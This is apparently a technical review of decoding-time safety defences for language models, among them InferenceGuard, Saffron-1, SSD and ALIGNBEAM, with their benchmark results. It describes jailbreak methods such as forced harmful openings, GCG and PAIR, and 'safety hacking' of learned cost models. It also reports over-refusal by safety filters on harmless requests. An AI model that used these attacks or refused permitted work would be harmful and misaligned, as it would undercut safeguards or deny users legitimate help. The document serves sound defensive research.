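| Block 4 | 0 → 6 left | 1 → −3 left | 0 → 10 left |
| Reward | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Score with the budget, n = 1,000 | 6 | −1,000 | 1 |
| Score with λ = 5 | −14 | −56 | 1 |

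Under the budget, the explanation wins, because differences in cost don't matter between responses that stay within the limit. With λ = 5, cost weighs so heavily that the bare refusal wins. With λ = 0.1, the scores would be 5.6, 7.7 and 1, and the advice on evasion would win. A λ between these values would favor the explanation here, but the right range varies by prompt.

Whether a response can include another block also depends on how much of its safety budget it has already used. A third block that uses 5 units takes the advice on evasion over the limit, but the same block would have left the explanation with 2 units.

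### A critic that reads the model's internal state

To judge an unfinished response, the system needs to predict whether its budget will last. Ji and colleagues train a value function, which they call a critic, to make this prediction. Its inputs are the language model's internal activity and the remaining budget, so it doesn't have to process the text from scratch. It has about 0.7 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion in the models it guides.

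The critic separately predicts whether the finished response will still have budget left and what its task cost will be. If the predicted chance of staying within budget is above 50%, the partial response's score is the predicted task cost. Otherwise, its score is the penalty n. Because the two predictions are separate, a developer can change n without retraining the critic.

For training data, the researchers sampled five responses from the language model to each of 37,400 prompts, about 187,000 in total, and scored them with a reward model and a cost model. InferenceGuard doesn't change the language model's weights, but it still requires substantial training, and a new language model would normally need a new critic because its internal activity would be different.

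Like Controlled Decoding's value function, the critic predicts what happens when the reference model finishes a response unaided, so it also scores prefixes too low when the search could still find a safe ending. For example, if the reference model would stay within budget 40% of the time from some prefix, the critic should give that prefix the full penalty, even though a search over many continuations would very probably find a safe one.

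The system can also run without a critic if the cost model can score unfinished text. It then updates the budget directly after each block and applies the reward model to the partial response, as ARGS does. A third variant combines direct scores with the critic's predictions.

### The search

InferenceGuard uses beam search over blocks, much like blockwise Controlled Decoding. With the settings in the experiments, it works as follows:

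1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the reference model.
2. Score each one using the budget, the critic or both.
3. If none looks safe, sample once more, but block every token that a failed continuation used at the same position.
4. Keep the best 32 partial responses and extend them in the same way, up to 128 tokens.
5. Return the best complete response.

A full-length response takes about 16,000 sampled tokens, or 128 for each token the user sees, and second attempts add to that.

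Blocking tokens steers the search away from openings that keep failing, but it also forces the model into wording it would rarely produce otherwise. In one published example, the version with the critic refuses to help cause economic panic because "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality". Blocked tokens may explain the odd phrasing, although the researchers also sampled from the full vocabulary with no top-p cutoff, which lets in more unlikely words.

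If the second attempt also fails, the search continues with the candidates it has. It has no built-in fallback refusal, so it can return a response that exceeds the safety budget.

### What "almost surely safe" means

The theorem applies to a strategy that minimises the expected task cost when the penalty for exhausting the budget is infinite. If that minimum is finite, the strategy stays within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability one.

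The proof is short. If the strategy had any positive chance of exhausting the budget, the infinite penalty would make its expected cost infinite. Its expected cost is finite, so the chance must be zero. The proof therefore depends mainly on the condition that the minimum is finite, which requires that a safe response exists.

A second theorem shows that the system can find this strategy from the model's internal activity instead of the text. It assumes that:

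- the internal state and the remaining budget determine the costs and the next state exactly
- the task cost is bounded, never negative, and satisfies a mild continuity condition
- the next state changes continuously with the current one

The theorem also shows that the best achievable cost under a finite penalty approaches the infinite-penalty value as n grows. In text generation, the system chooses every token and nothing else is random, so a finite n above the worst possible task cost is enough to make any response within budget score better than any response over it.

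The budget argument works only if safety costs are never negative, so that a response that exceeds the budget can't get back under it. But Ji and colleagues use a cost model from Dai and colleagues that gives harmless responses negative scores. If the system counted these scores, harmless text would add to the remaining budget, and a long polite opening could offset a harmful passage later. Setting negative scores to zero would prevent this, but Ji and colleagues don't mention doing so.

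### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee concerns the cost model's scores. If the cost model gives dangerous instructions a total of 2, they fit within a budget of 10. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for an unsafe output that passes a learned safety check, and a search through many candidates has many chances to find one. The size of the budget is also a choice. Any score above zero counts as harmful in this cost model, so a budget of 10 can admit text that the model scores as somewhat harmful.

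If no response to a prompt stays within the budget, the minimum cost is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. *Safety Game* (2025) handles such prompts by including a safe default response among the candidates and capping the output's risk relative to that default. InferenceGuard could similarly add a stock refusal to its candidates, so the user would at worst get an unhelpful answer.

Even when a safe response exists, a search may not find it. If 1% of continuations are safe, 128 independent samples miss all of them 28% of the time. The theorem describes the best strategy over all possible responses, which no practical search can examine. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proves a more modest result for best-of-N sampling. With a large enough fixed penalty on cost above the limit, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most a small margin, provided that at least one of the N samples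 is safe. This condition is much more realistic, but whether it holds depends on what the reference model tends to write.

The theorem does not exclude adversarial prompts, but an attack can undermine the conditions for a safe result by making safe continuations much rarer. It might also cause errors in the cost model's scores, which depend on the prompt as well as the response. Ji and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they leave open whether the guarantee would hold in that setting.

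### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with 3,400 test prompts. The safety rate is the share of responses whose total cost is at most 10. Ji and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models: Alpaca-7B, which has little safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which is Alpaca-7B after three rounds of Safe RLHF.

They gave the baselines a safety term too. The "fixed penalty" versions subtract 5 times the cost from the reward, and the "budget" versions use InferenceGuard's penalty for overspending. The results for Alpaca-7B were:

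| Method | Safety rate | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Best of 500, fixed penalty | 52.17% | 6.04 | 145 |
| Best of 500, budget | 65.74% | 7.78 | 145 |
| Beam search (128), fixed penalty | 50.19% | 6.58 | 32 |
| Beam search (128), budget | 58.89% | 8.29 | 39 |
| ARGS, fixed penalty | 75.8% | 3.21 | 111 |
| ARGS, cost model | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 |
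| InferenceGuard | 88.14% | 7.08 | 65 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 |

For Beaver-7B-v3, they were:

| Method | Safety rate | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best of 200, fixed penalty | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
| Best of 200, budget | 97.76% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beam search (128), fixed penalty | 87.35% | 8.63 | 64 |
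| Beam search (128), budget | 97.36% | 10.31 | 39 |
| ARGS, fixed penalty | 81% | 2.26 | 127 |
| ARGS, cost model | 98.4% | 0.01 | 90 |
| InferenceGuard | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

The researchers also tested RE-Control, which adjusts the model's internal activity during generation. It changed the safety rate by less than half a point on either model. They left out budget versions of ARGS and RE-Control because these methods commit to one token at a time. The budget doesn't influence these methods until it runs out, when they can no longer change earlier tokens.

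The cost model that guided the search was also used to determine which responses counted as safe, and the reward model that guided the search was also used to score helpfulness. No human or independent judge rated the responses. A method can have a high safety rate and still produce poor text. On Beaver, ARGS guided by the cost model reached a safety rate of 98.4%, but its answer about counterfeit goods began "There are unfortunately been a significant and steady rise worldwide". InferenceGuard's published examples are far more readable, and its rewards are much higher.

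The budget versions beat the fixed-penalty versions in both safety and reward, but this comparison may not be fair. Plain Alpaca went over budget on 70.5% of prompts, yet its average cost was only 1.33. If both figures measured the same total, the remaining responses would have to average below −19. More likely, the average cost is a score for the finished response, while the safety rate uses a running total. In that case, the fixed-penalty methods may have minimised one quantity and been evaluated on a different one. The researchers also used a penalty weight of 5 almost throughout, trying 10 only once, whereas Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on a small set of prompts.

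Most of InferenceGuard's advantage on Alpaca seems to come from the second attempt with blocked tokens. With the same number of candidates, beam search with a budget reached 58.89%, and Ji and colleagues attribute its unsafe answers to it being "blind to its previous mistakes". InferenceGuard without the critic reached 88.14%, and the critic added only 2.9 points. The response times fit this explanation. On Alpaca, InferenceGuard took 65 seconds and beam search with a budget took 39, but on Beaver both took 39, which suggests that InferenceGuard rarely needed a second attempt there.

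### What the gap between the models says about fine-tuning

Because Beaver is a fine-tuned version of Alpaca, the two tables allow a rough comparison between search and safety fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone raised the safety rate from 29% to 76%, with almost no change in response time. Search alone raised it to 91%, but each response took about 65 times as long. Using both raised it to 100% and gave a higher reward than either method alone. Each response then took 39 seconds, compared with 71 for search alone.

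The best-of-N results help explain why the combination works so well. The budget penalty makes the system choose a safe response whenever it has one, so a failure should mean that every sample was over budget. On Alpaca, 34% of prompts failed even with 500 samples. If each sample had even a 1% chance of being within budget, 500 samples would nearly always include one that was, so for about a third of the prompts Alpaca almost never wrote a response that the cost model scored as within budget. On Beaver, only 2% of prompts failed with 200 samples.

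Safe RLHF had therefore made acceptable responses common enough for the search to find. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* relies on the same effect by applying best-of-N to a safety-tuned model, which is likely to produce safe candidates. On Alpaca, InferenceGuard had to redirect responses partway through and block the tokens the model was most likely to produce, and it still failed on 9% of prompts. The perfect score on Beaver is evidence for adding search to safety fine-tuning, but it gives little reason to expect the same result from search alone.

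Search on Alpaca scored higher than Beaver without search, 91% against 76%, but the measure favours search because InferenceGuard used the grading cost model while generating each response and Beaver did not. The cost model also put 24% of Beaver's responses over budget, far more than the 2.45% that human labellers judged harmful in the Safe RLHF study, which used different prompts.

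## Saffron-1: the computing cost of searching for safe text

InferenceGuard samples about 128 tokens for every token the user sees. Drawing 128 complete responses and keeping the safest would take roughly as much computation. Qiu and colleagues found that, in their tests, this simple sampling prevented more harm than two kinds of search given the same amount of computation. They attributed this to the number of calls search makes to the scoring model, and built Saffron-1, a search that needs far fewer. Saffron-1, released in June 2025, beat sampling with the same amount of computation, but four in ten attacks still succeeded on the harder of two test sets. The tests covered one language model, one attack and very short responses.

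### Sampling beat search at equal cost

The attack forced the model to begin its answer with a harmful opening, such as "Step 1: Prepare the content:" for a question about distributing pirated films. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier research in which this attack succeeded every time against Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5. They tested it on Llama 3 8B, a Meta chat model, using the 330 pairs of harmful instructions and answers that Qi and colleagues had built. They fixed the first ten tokens of each answer and let the model write at most 32 more. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, scored the text the model added.

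Saffron-1 compares best-of-N with Rebase, a reward-guided beam search, and with DeAL, whose trial continuations it classifies as a form of tree search. It measures cost in TFLOP (trillions of arithmetic operations). By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 0.5 TFLOP to write 32 tokens, plus a little more to read the prompt.

At a budget of about 90 TFLOP, the attack success rate was about 50% for best-of-N sampling, 70% for beam search and 80% for DeAL. This surprised the researchers, because search often beats sampling on reasoning problems. They note that those problems have a fixed answer, so a system can check its candidates by majority vote, while a safe response can take many forms. But best-of-N didn't use a vote here either, so this explains why search lost an advantage but not why sampling did better.

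### Counting calls to the scoring model

Their main explanation is cost. Best-of-N calls the scorer once for each complete response, while a search that picks every token by its score calls it once for every candidate at every step. Suppose that each method works on 32 responses of 32 tokens, and that beam search considers four candidates for each next token:

| Method | Tokens the language model processes | Scorer calls | Tokens the scorer reads |
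|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 1,024 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Beam search, four candidates | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| One call for all candidates | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

These settings are invented and leave out the prompt. The last column assumes that the scorer stores its earlier results and reads only the new token. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) explains that if the scorer instead rereads the whole response at each step, the number of tokens it processes grows with the square of the response's length. For beam search in this example, that would be about 68,000 tokens. A scorer with an eighth of the language model's parameters would use about eight times as much computation as the language model if it reread everything, and about half as much as the language model if it stored its results.

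Qiu and colleagues also varied how much each search explored:

| Search | Setting | TFLOP | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2 branches | 122 | 78.1% |
| Beam search | 4 branches | 320 | 56.2% |
| DeAL | No look-ahead | 81 | 90.6% |
| DeAL | 2 tokens of look-ahead | 87 | 87.5% |

Beam search with four branches used more than three times the 90 TFLOP that best-of-N used to reach 50%, and it still let through more attacks. Going from two branches to four multiplied the computation by 2.6. Doubling the scorer calls could at most double the computation, so something else must have grown too, perhaps the number of partial responses that the search kept.

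The samples were small. This part of the study used a tenth of the prompts, and all four rates are rounded multiples of 1/32, so the extra branches seem to have stopped seven more attacks out of 32, and the look-ahead only one. One of DeAL's own tests used a look-ahead of up to 32 tokens, so a trial with two tokens provides little evidence about the value of looking ahead.

### An efficiency score that depends on its ceiling

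To combine safety and cost in one number, Qiu and colleagues define efficiency as follows:

efficiency = log(compute ceiling ÷ compute used) ÷ attack success rate

Beam search scored 1.80 with two branches and 0.80 with four. DeAL scored 0.24 without look-ahead and 0.16 with it. Qiu and colleagues conclude that more exploration makes a search less efficient, which they call the exploration–efficiency dilemma.

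The ceiling was 500 TFLOP for beam search and 100 for DeAL, so the scores of the two methods aren't comparable. With a ceiling of 500 for both, DeAL would score 2.01 without look-ahead and 2.00 with it, so it would beat beam search and look-ahead would have a negligible effect. The order of the settings also depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling above about 700 TFLOP, DeAL would score higher with look-ahead than without it, and above about 3,800, four branches would score higher than two. The comparison at 90 TFLOP is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a ceiling.

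The Saffron-1 evidence also concerns searches that call the scorer very often. In the InferenceGuard experiments on Beaver-7B-v3, the scorer rated blocks of 32 tokens, and beam search with a safety budget was about as safe as best-of-200 and took a third less time.

### One call for all the candidates

Saffron-1 still searches token by token, but its scorer, which Qiu and colleagues call a multifurcation reward model, rates every possible next token at once. In their example, the text so far is "to make a". An ordinary scorer needs three calls to score "bomb" (−5.4), "plan" (+1.2) and "cake" (+3.7) as the next token. The multifurcation model needs one call, which returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the system looks up the three it needs.

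Others had described this design before. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) contrasts scorers that rate all candidates in one pass with scorers that need k passes for k candidates. FaRMA, which Rashid and colleagues released four months before Saffron-1, also scores the whole vocabulary in one call. Qiu and colleagues applied the idea to safety and built a wide search around it:

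1. Keep N partial responses.
2. For each one, list the next tokens that top-p sampling would allow, with p at 0.8.
3. Call the scorer once per partial response to rate all the tokens on its list.
4. Keep the N extended responses with the highest scores, and repeat.

The language model's probabilities only determine which tokens are on the list. After that, a token with a probability of 0.05 is chosen over one with 0.70 if its score is even slightly higher. The wording therefore depends heavily on the scorer, whereas the exponential rule for token reweighting always takes the model's original probability into account.

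Like ARGS, Saffron-1 scores the unfinished text as it stands. It does not generate trial continuations or predict the final outcome. It looks ahead only in the sense that it keeps many partial responses and so delays choosing between them.

### Training on the tokens that occur

To train such a scorer on every candidate, Llama Guard would have to rate each possible next token separately, which would bring back the cost that the design is meant to avoid. Qiu and colleagues used only tokens that occur in existing text. They ran Llama Guard on the prefixes of conversations in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and saved the results as Safety4M, a dataset of 4 million scores. Training then minimises this error for each prefix:

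(predicted score for the token that came next − Llama Guard's score for the prefix with that token added)²

If the training data contains "to make a cake", that example corrects only the prediction for "cake" after "to make a". The predictions for "bomb" and "plan" have to be learned from other examples.

The scorer started as a copy of Llama Guard, and training changed only a small part of it, in a single pass over at most the first 128 tokens of each conversation. Llama Guard's scores ran from −10 to +10, and most of the new scorer's predictions were within 1 point of them. But many candidates in a search never followed the same prefix in the training text, so the scorer has to generalise from similar sentences. A close fit on text from the corpus wouldn't show how well it generalises.

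Some tokens, including many from languages other than English, never occur in the corpus. Qiu and colleagues prove that training never adjusts one component of these tokens' scores, a constant in the scorer's last layer, so this constant keeps its arbitrary starting value. An accidentally high score could lead the search to choose a meaningless or unsafe token. Saffron-1 avoids this by giving every unseen token a score of minus infinity. The rule is crude because it still allows a token that occurs only once in the corpus, whose score may be nearly as unreliable. It would presumably also prevent answers in languages that the corpus lacks.

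### Sharing stored results between branches

A language model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for each token it reads, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a search, many partial responses begin with the same words, and a simple implementation computes and stores the same results for each response. Saffron-1 keeps the cache in a trie, a tree in which each shared opening appears only once.

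Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with the phrases "To make a bomb", "To make a cake" and "To make friends". Stored separately, the phrases take up eleven entries, one per word. The trie needs six, because all three phrases share "To make" and two also share "a". The saving grows with the length of the shared openings.

Best-of-N gains less from this caching because independent samples usually share little beyond the prompt. Qiu and colleagues used the same caching for best-of-N when they compared how much computation the methods need. They don't mention using it for Rebase or DeAL, which could have gained more. If those two ran without it, their poor results partly reflect a less efficient implementation.

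### Results at equal compute

The main comparison used all 330 prompts, along with 200 from a second benchmark, Ai2 Refusals. The researchers set each method to use as much computation on average as best-of-32. The table gives attack success rates:

| Method | Harmful HEx-PHI (330 prompts) | Ai2 Refusals (200 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| DeAL | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search (Rebase) | 75.8% | 41.5% |
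| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| Saffron-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Qiu and colleagues estimate that Saffron-1 uses 59.7 TFLOP on Ai2 Refusals, and that reaching an attack success rate of about 40% on Harmful HEx-PHI takes about 60 TFLOP with Saffron-1 and about 190 with the best of the other methods. Saffron-1's gains support their view that search had failed mainly because it needed too much computation, since the new scorer imitates Llama Guard's judgments and differs mostly in needing less computation. However, they didn't test the scorer, the ban on unseen tokens and the shared cache separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

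If every sample for every prompt had an 89.7% chance of being harmful, all 32 would be harmful only 3% of the time, yet 58.2% of the attacks on Best-of-32 succeeded. Either the fixed opening makes safe continuations extremely rare for many prompts, or Llama Guard often fails to pick the safe one. A search can help when safe continuations are rare, because it can build on a partial response that has begun to move away from harmful content, but it can do little about Llama Guard's mistakes, because the new scorer has learned to copy them.

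The number of partial responses, N, controls both the cost and the safety of Saffron-1. On Harmful HEx-PHI:

| Search width N | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% |
| 1 | 82.7% |
| 2 | 74.2% |
| 4 | 66.7% |
| 8 | 55.8% |
| 16 | 49.7% |
| 32 | 38.2% |
| 64 | 33.6% |

Each doubling of the width lowered the attack success rate by about 8 points on average. Because each doubling also roughly doubles the work, each further point takes more computation than the last. At the largest width in the table, a third of the attacks still succeeded.

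A single partial response achieved only an eighth of the improvement seen at width 64. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a later system guided by a safety-tuned model and reports that one beam gave about 80% of the system's safety gain at roughly 2× overhead, while three beams with a judge gave the rest at about 5×. The two systems faced different tests, but the contrast suggests that better guidance can reduce the need for a wide search.

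### What the tests leave out

Thirty-two tokens is about two sentences. A response can turn harmful after that, and a set of instructions may not have reached its dangerous part. Qiu and colleagues don't name the model that judged the final responses. If it was Llama Guard again, Saffron-1 was optimising its responses for the same model that graded them. They report the number of arithmetic operations but not response times, which matter to users. Best-of-N can generate all its samples independently, while Saffron-1 has to compare its partial responses after every token.

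The tests include no harmless requests, so they can't show whether Saffron-1 makes a model refuse too often. They also omit the simplest use of Llama Guard, which is to check the finished response and replace it with a standard refusal if it looks unsafe. *ALIGNBEAM* reports that Llama Guard filters blocked nearly everything on adversarial benchmarks but also refused about 34.5% of harmless requests in one test set and 38% to 39% in another. A scorer that learned from Llama Guard could have some of the same excess caution.

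The results have limited practical value because of the attack tested, in which the user fixes the opening words of the model's reply. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence can't protect open models, because anyone with the weights can generate text without the search. It works only where a provider controls generation, and that provider can stop users from fixing the opening words. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's release note, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support pre-written openings. Saffron-1 might still help against attacks that get the model to write a compliant opening itself, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test any.

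A provider would also need to train a separate scorer for each tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Models that use the same tokeniser can share a scorer.

### Comparison with deeper fine-tuning

Qiu and colleagues compared Saffron-1 with Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning method, which trains a model to recover from a harmful opening. They compared only text quality, using responses to the Harmful HEx-PHI attacks and a search width of 32. The fine-tuned model repeated the same phrases across responses. It began 76.97% of them with "I cannot fulfill your request", and 80.91% contained a sentence that starts "I'm just an AI".

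There are six selected examples of Saffron-1's responses, but no equivalent count. Some are more useful than a bare refusal. When a user asked which drug to inject for suicide, the model offered support and suggested a crisis hotline. Others are odd, such as "As a professional ethics enthusiast, I am absolutely against torture". Neither human evaluators nor a judge model rated the two sets of responses.

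The repetition may not come from the deeper fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already began nearly all its refusals with the same few words. Qiu and colleagues don't say which model they fine-tuned for their comparison, but the stock phrases match Llama 2's. If it was Llama 2, the examples mainly contrast Llama 2 with Llama 3.

The fine-tuned model appears to be much safer than Saffron-1. If the 80.91% of responses with the stock phrase were all refusals, at most 19% of the attacks succeeded, half of Saffron-1's 38.2% at the same width. In their own test with ten fixed tokens, Qi and colleagues had cut the attack success rate from 51.5% to 2.9%. The two studies used different settings, and Llama 3 8B was much easier to attack without a defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The fine-tuned model also needs no extra computation to generate text.

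Longer openings weaken that advantage. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested deeper fine-tuning with openings up to hundreds of tokens long, taken from harmful responses, and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, the fine-tuned model refused only about 40% of the time. Qi and colleagues had trained on openings of at most 100 tokens, which may explain the decline. Saffron-1 doesn't depend on training the language model to recover, so it might resist long openings better, but Qiu and colleagues tested it only with ten-token openings.

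## Steering a large model with a small safety-tuned one

Saffron-1 needs a trained scorer and a wide search. A safety-tuned language model can guide a larger model with less computation, because its next-token probabilities already favour the openings of safe responses. Mixing those probabilities with the larger model's avoids the need for trial continuations. This works best against attacks on the opening of a response, and one design also speeds up generation. Nearly all of these methods still depend on fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model is often much smaller than the one it protects.

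### Mixing two sets of probabilities

The basic formula gives each candidate token a new score:

new score = P(large) + α × (P(small) − P(large))

P(large) and P(small) are the probabilities that the two models assign to the token after the same prefix, and α sets the strength of the steering. For α between 0 and 1, the result is a weighted average. The table applies the formula to the bank-robbery question, with invented probabilities for the small safety-tuned model.

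| Token | Large model | Small model | Mix, α = 0.3 | Mix, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| "Robbing" | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| "I" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

A system that always picks the highest-scoring token would still choose "To" at α = 0.3, and would switch to "I" once α passed about 0.36. Some systems set α above 1, which can make scores negative. Only the order of the scores matters if the system picks the top token, but a system that samples has to turn the scores back into probabilities.

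The small model reads only the prefix, but its probabilities can reflect what is likely to come later. The derivation behind weak-to-strong search showed that, in the ideal case, preference training changes each token's probability by exactly the look-ahead factor. The look-ahead is then done once, during training, and reused for every later response.

Mixing is cruder than the exponential rule because it adds probabilities instead of multiplying them. If the large model gives a token a one-in-a-million chance and the small model gives it 0.5, the mix at α = 0.8 gives it 0.4. That helps when the token begins a refusal, but mixing also promotes the small model's mistakes in arithmetic or grammar. Practical systems therefore limit which tokens the small model can promote, or when.

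### Two predecessors from 2024

*SafeDecoding* (2024) combines the original model with a copy of the same size that has been fine-tuned to refuse more reliably. It applies the formula to the first few tokens of each response, using only candidates that rank near the top of both models' lists. This cut the success rate of GCG attack strings from 100% to 4% for Vicuna and from 32% to 0% for Llama 2. The success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 88% to 4% for Vicuna and from 18% to 4% for Llama 2.

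Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SAFEINFER*, fine-tuned a model to give harmful answers instead of safe ones. Their system first adds a vector, computed from examples of safe answers, to the target model's internal activations. It then lowers the probability of tokens that are likely under either the target or the harmful model, with the largest net penalty on those most likely under the harmful model.

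Using both steps cut the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-chat on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, from 49.1% to 3.6%. Subtraction alone cut it to 5.5% and the vector alone only to 23.6%, so most of the benefit came from the subtraction, which uses the harmful model. The starting rate is surprisingly high because Qi and colleagues measured 1.5% for the same model on harmful instructions. The prompts or the judge must have differed a great deal.

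### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) aim to protect a large model without fine-tuning it or a copy of it. Their method, SSD, uses TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model that they fine-tuned to recover from harmful openings. When they put TinyLlama directly into SafeDecoding's formula, with Llama-2-13B-chat as the large model, a high α badly damaged performance on mathematics and a low α gave too little protection. SSD therefore switches between two modes, depending on how well the models agree.

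It gets the measure of agreement from speculative sampling, an established way to speed up generation:

1. TinyLlama drafts several tokens.
2. The large model computes its own probabilities at all the drafted positions in one parallel pass, which takes much less time than generating the tokens one by one.
3. The system mixes the two models' probabilities and picks a token at each position. At the first pick that differs from the draft, it discards the rest of the draft.
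4. Every few tokens, it computes the match ratio, the share of recent tokens that TinyLlama drafted and the mix accepted.
5. A high ratio selects the helpfulness mode for the next tokens, and a low ratio selects the safety mode.

On an ordinary question, both models tend to continue similarly. After a forced harmful opening, the large model tends to continue the harmful response while TinyLlama tends to refuse, so the ratio drops.

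Generation starts in the helpfulness mode. In this mode, α is 0.3 for Llama 2, and candidate tokens must rank high with both models. If none of the large model's top few tokens qualifies, the system uses the large model's list of candidates. In the safety mode, α rises to 0.8 and a candidate needs to rank high with only one of the models. The system can then choose a refusal even if the large model assigns it a low probability.

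If α is too high in the helpfulness mode, the mix resembles TinyLlama more closely and accepts more of its drafts, which makes the match ratio less useful for telling harmful requests from ordinary ones. Raising this α from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the success rate of 20-token forced openings from 5.5% to 8.2%.

The main test used forced openings on the HEx-PHI instructions. The table gives attack success rates, including the rate after training the large model itself to recover.

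| Large model | Forced tokens | No defence | SafeDecoding | Large model fine-tuned | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 33% | 34% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 | 35% | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 | 25% | 25% | not tested | 3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 28% | 30% | not tested | 8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 10 | 68% | 65% | 21% | 11% |
| Vicuna 7B | 40 | 66% | 65% | 25% | 15% |

SafeDecoding had almost no effect. This may be only partly because its second model had not learned to recover from a harmful opening. When Shen and colleagues retrained that model to do so, 10-token openings still succeeded 71% of the time on Vicuna. SafeDecoding considers only tokens that both models rank highly, so it can exclude a refusal that the large model ranks low.

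SSD nearly matched fine-tuning on Llama 2 and beat it on Vicuna. The Vicuna result is less certain, because Shen and colleagues reran SSD with TinyLlama trained in the same way and found attack success rates of 26% to 32%. Their test on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supports the method, as the rate fell from 50% to about 5% for 10-token openings.

In the original experiments, SSD had little effect on helpfulness. Ratings of general answers fell by less than 4%, and false refusals on XSTest rose only from 20.0% to 20.8% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 29.6% after fine-tuning. Mathematics scores fell more, from 15.9 to 13.7 for Llama-2-7B and from 32.3 to 26.5 for Llama-2-13B, but they measure word overlap with a reference solution, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

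Shen and colleagues counted correct answers and found a larger loss on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 81.5% to 69.1%. The model's error rate on XSTest rose from 15.6% to 31.6%. Qwen3-8B lost no accuracy in mathematics, so how much performance drops depends heavily on which two models the developer combines.

SSD reduced the time per token by 8% for Vicuna, 11% for Llama-2-7B and 29% for Llama-2-13B. Every other generation-time method with a published time in the earlier comparisons made responses slower. However, the baseline ran without speculative sampling, which could speed up a fine-tuned model too. SSD also requires fine-tuning a small model that has the same vocabulary as the large one.

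### ALIGNBEAM and models with different vocabularies

Fine-tuning a model for medicine or finance can make it less safe, and companies that do this may not have a small, safe model with the same vocabulary to steer it. *ALIGNBEAM* lets them use a small, safe model from another family instead, without further training. In nearly all its experiments, that small model is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Alibaba.

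To connect the vocabularies, the system takes the helper's 50 most likely next tokens, turns each into text and divides that text again with the large model's tokeniser. If the result is a single token, the system mixes the two models' probabilities for it, with α at 0.5. About 12% of the helper's tokens become several tokens in the other vocabulary, and the default version drops them. Generation then works as follows:

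1. Mix the probabilities for the first token and keep the three highest-scoring candidates.
2. Extend each candidate with five more mixed tokens, always taking the highest-scoring one.
3. Let the large model complete all three responses alone.
4. Have a judge, again Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rate each response for harm from 1 to 5, and return the safest.

The last two steps add look-ahead, since the choice among the three openings depends on the text that follows them.

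The main tests covered five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of which specialize in medicine, finance or mathematics. *ALIGNBEAM*'s abstract for the 2026 ICML conference refers to seven pairs of models. The table shows averages over the five models, scored first by matching refusal phrases and then by each benchmark's own judge.

| Benchmark | Refusals, before → after | Judged harmless, before → after |
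|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 38.1% → 91.5% | 66.5% → 97.2% |
| HarmBench | 25.9% → 76.4% | 54.2% → 89.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 19.5% → 21.0% | 26.8% → 31.4% |

The gains on AdvBench and HarmBench are larger when measured by phrase matching than by a judge. *ALIGNBEAM* attributes the gap to garbled text from the unprotected models, which the judge rates as harmless even though it contains no refusal. Phrase matching also wrongly counts a response as a refusal when it apologises and then gives the harmful answer. The mathematics model produced such responses so often that it needed 20 mixed tokens instead of six.

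The method barely helped on WildJailbreak, whose prompts hide harmful requests in longer scenarios. The small model influences only the opening of the response, so the large model can still produce harmful content later.

For Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without safety training, mixing only the first three tokens raised the combined refusal rate on AdvBench and HarmBench from 27% to 89%, and mixing the first 20 raised it to 93%. The look-ahead step added no measurable safety. Without the judge, refusals rose from 94.4% to 97.9% on AdvBench and from 40.0% to 46.4% on XSTest. *ALIGNBEAM* treats the XSTest increase as a loss of helpfulness, but 200 of XSTest's 450 prompts are harmful, so some of the extra refusals may have been correct.

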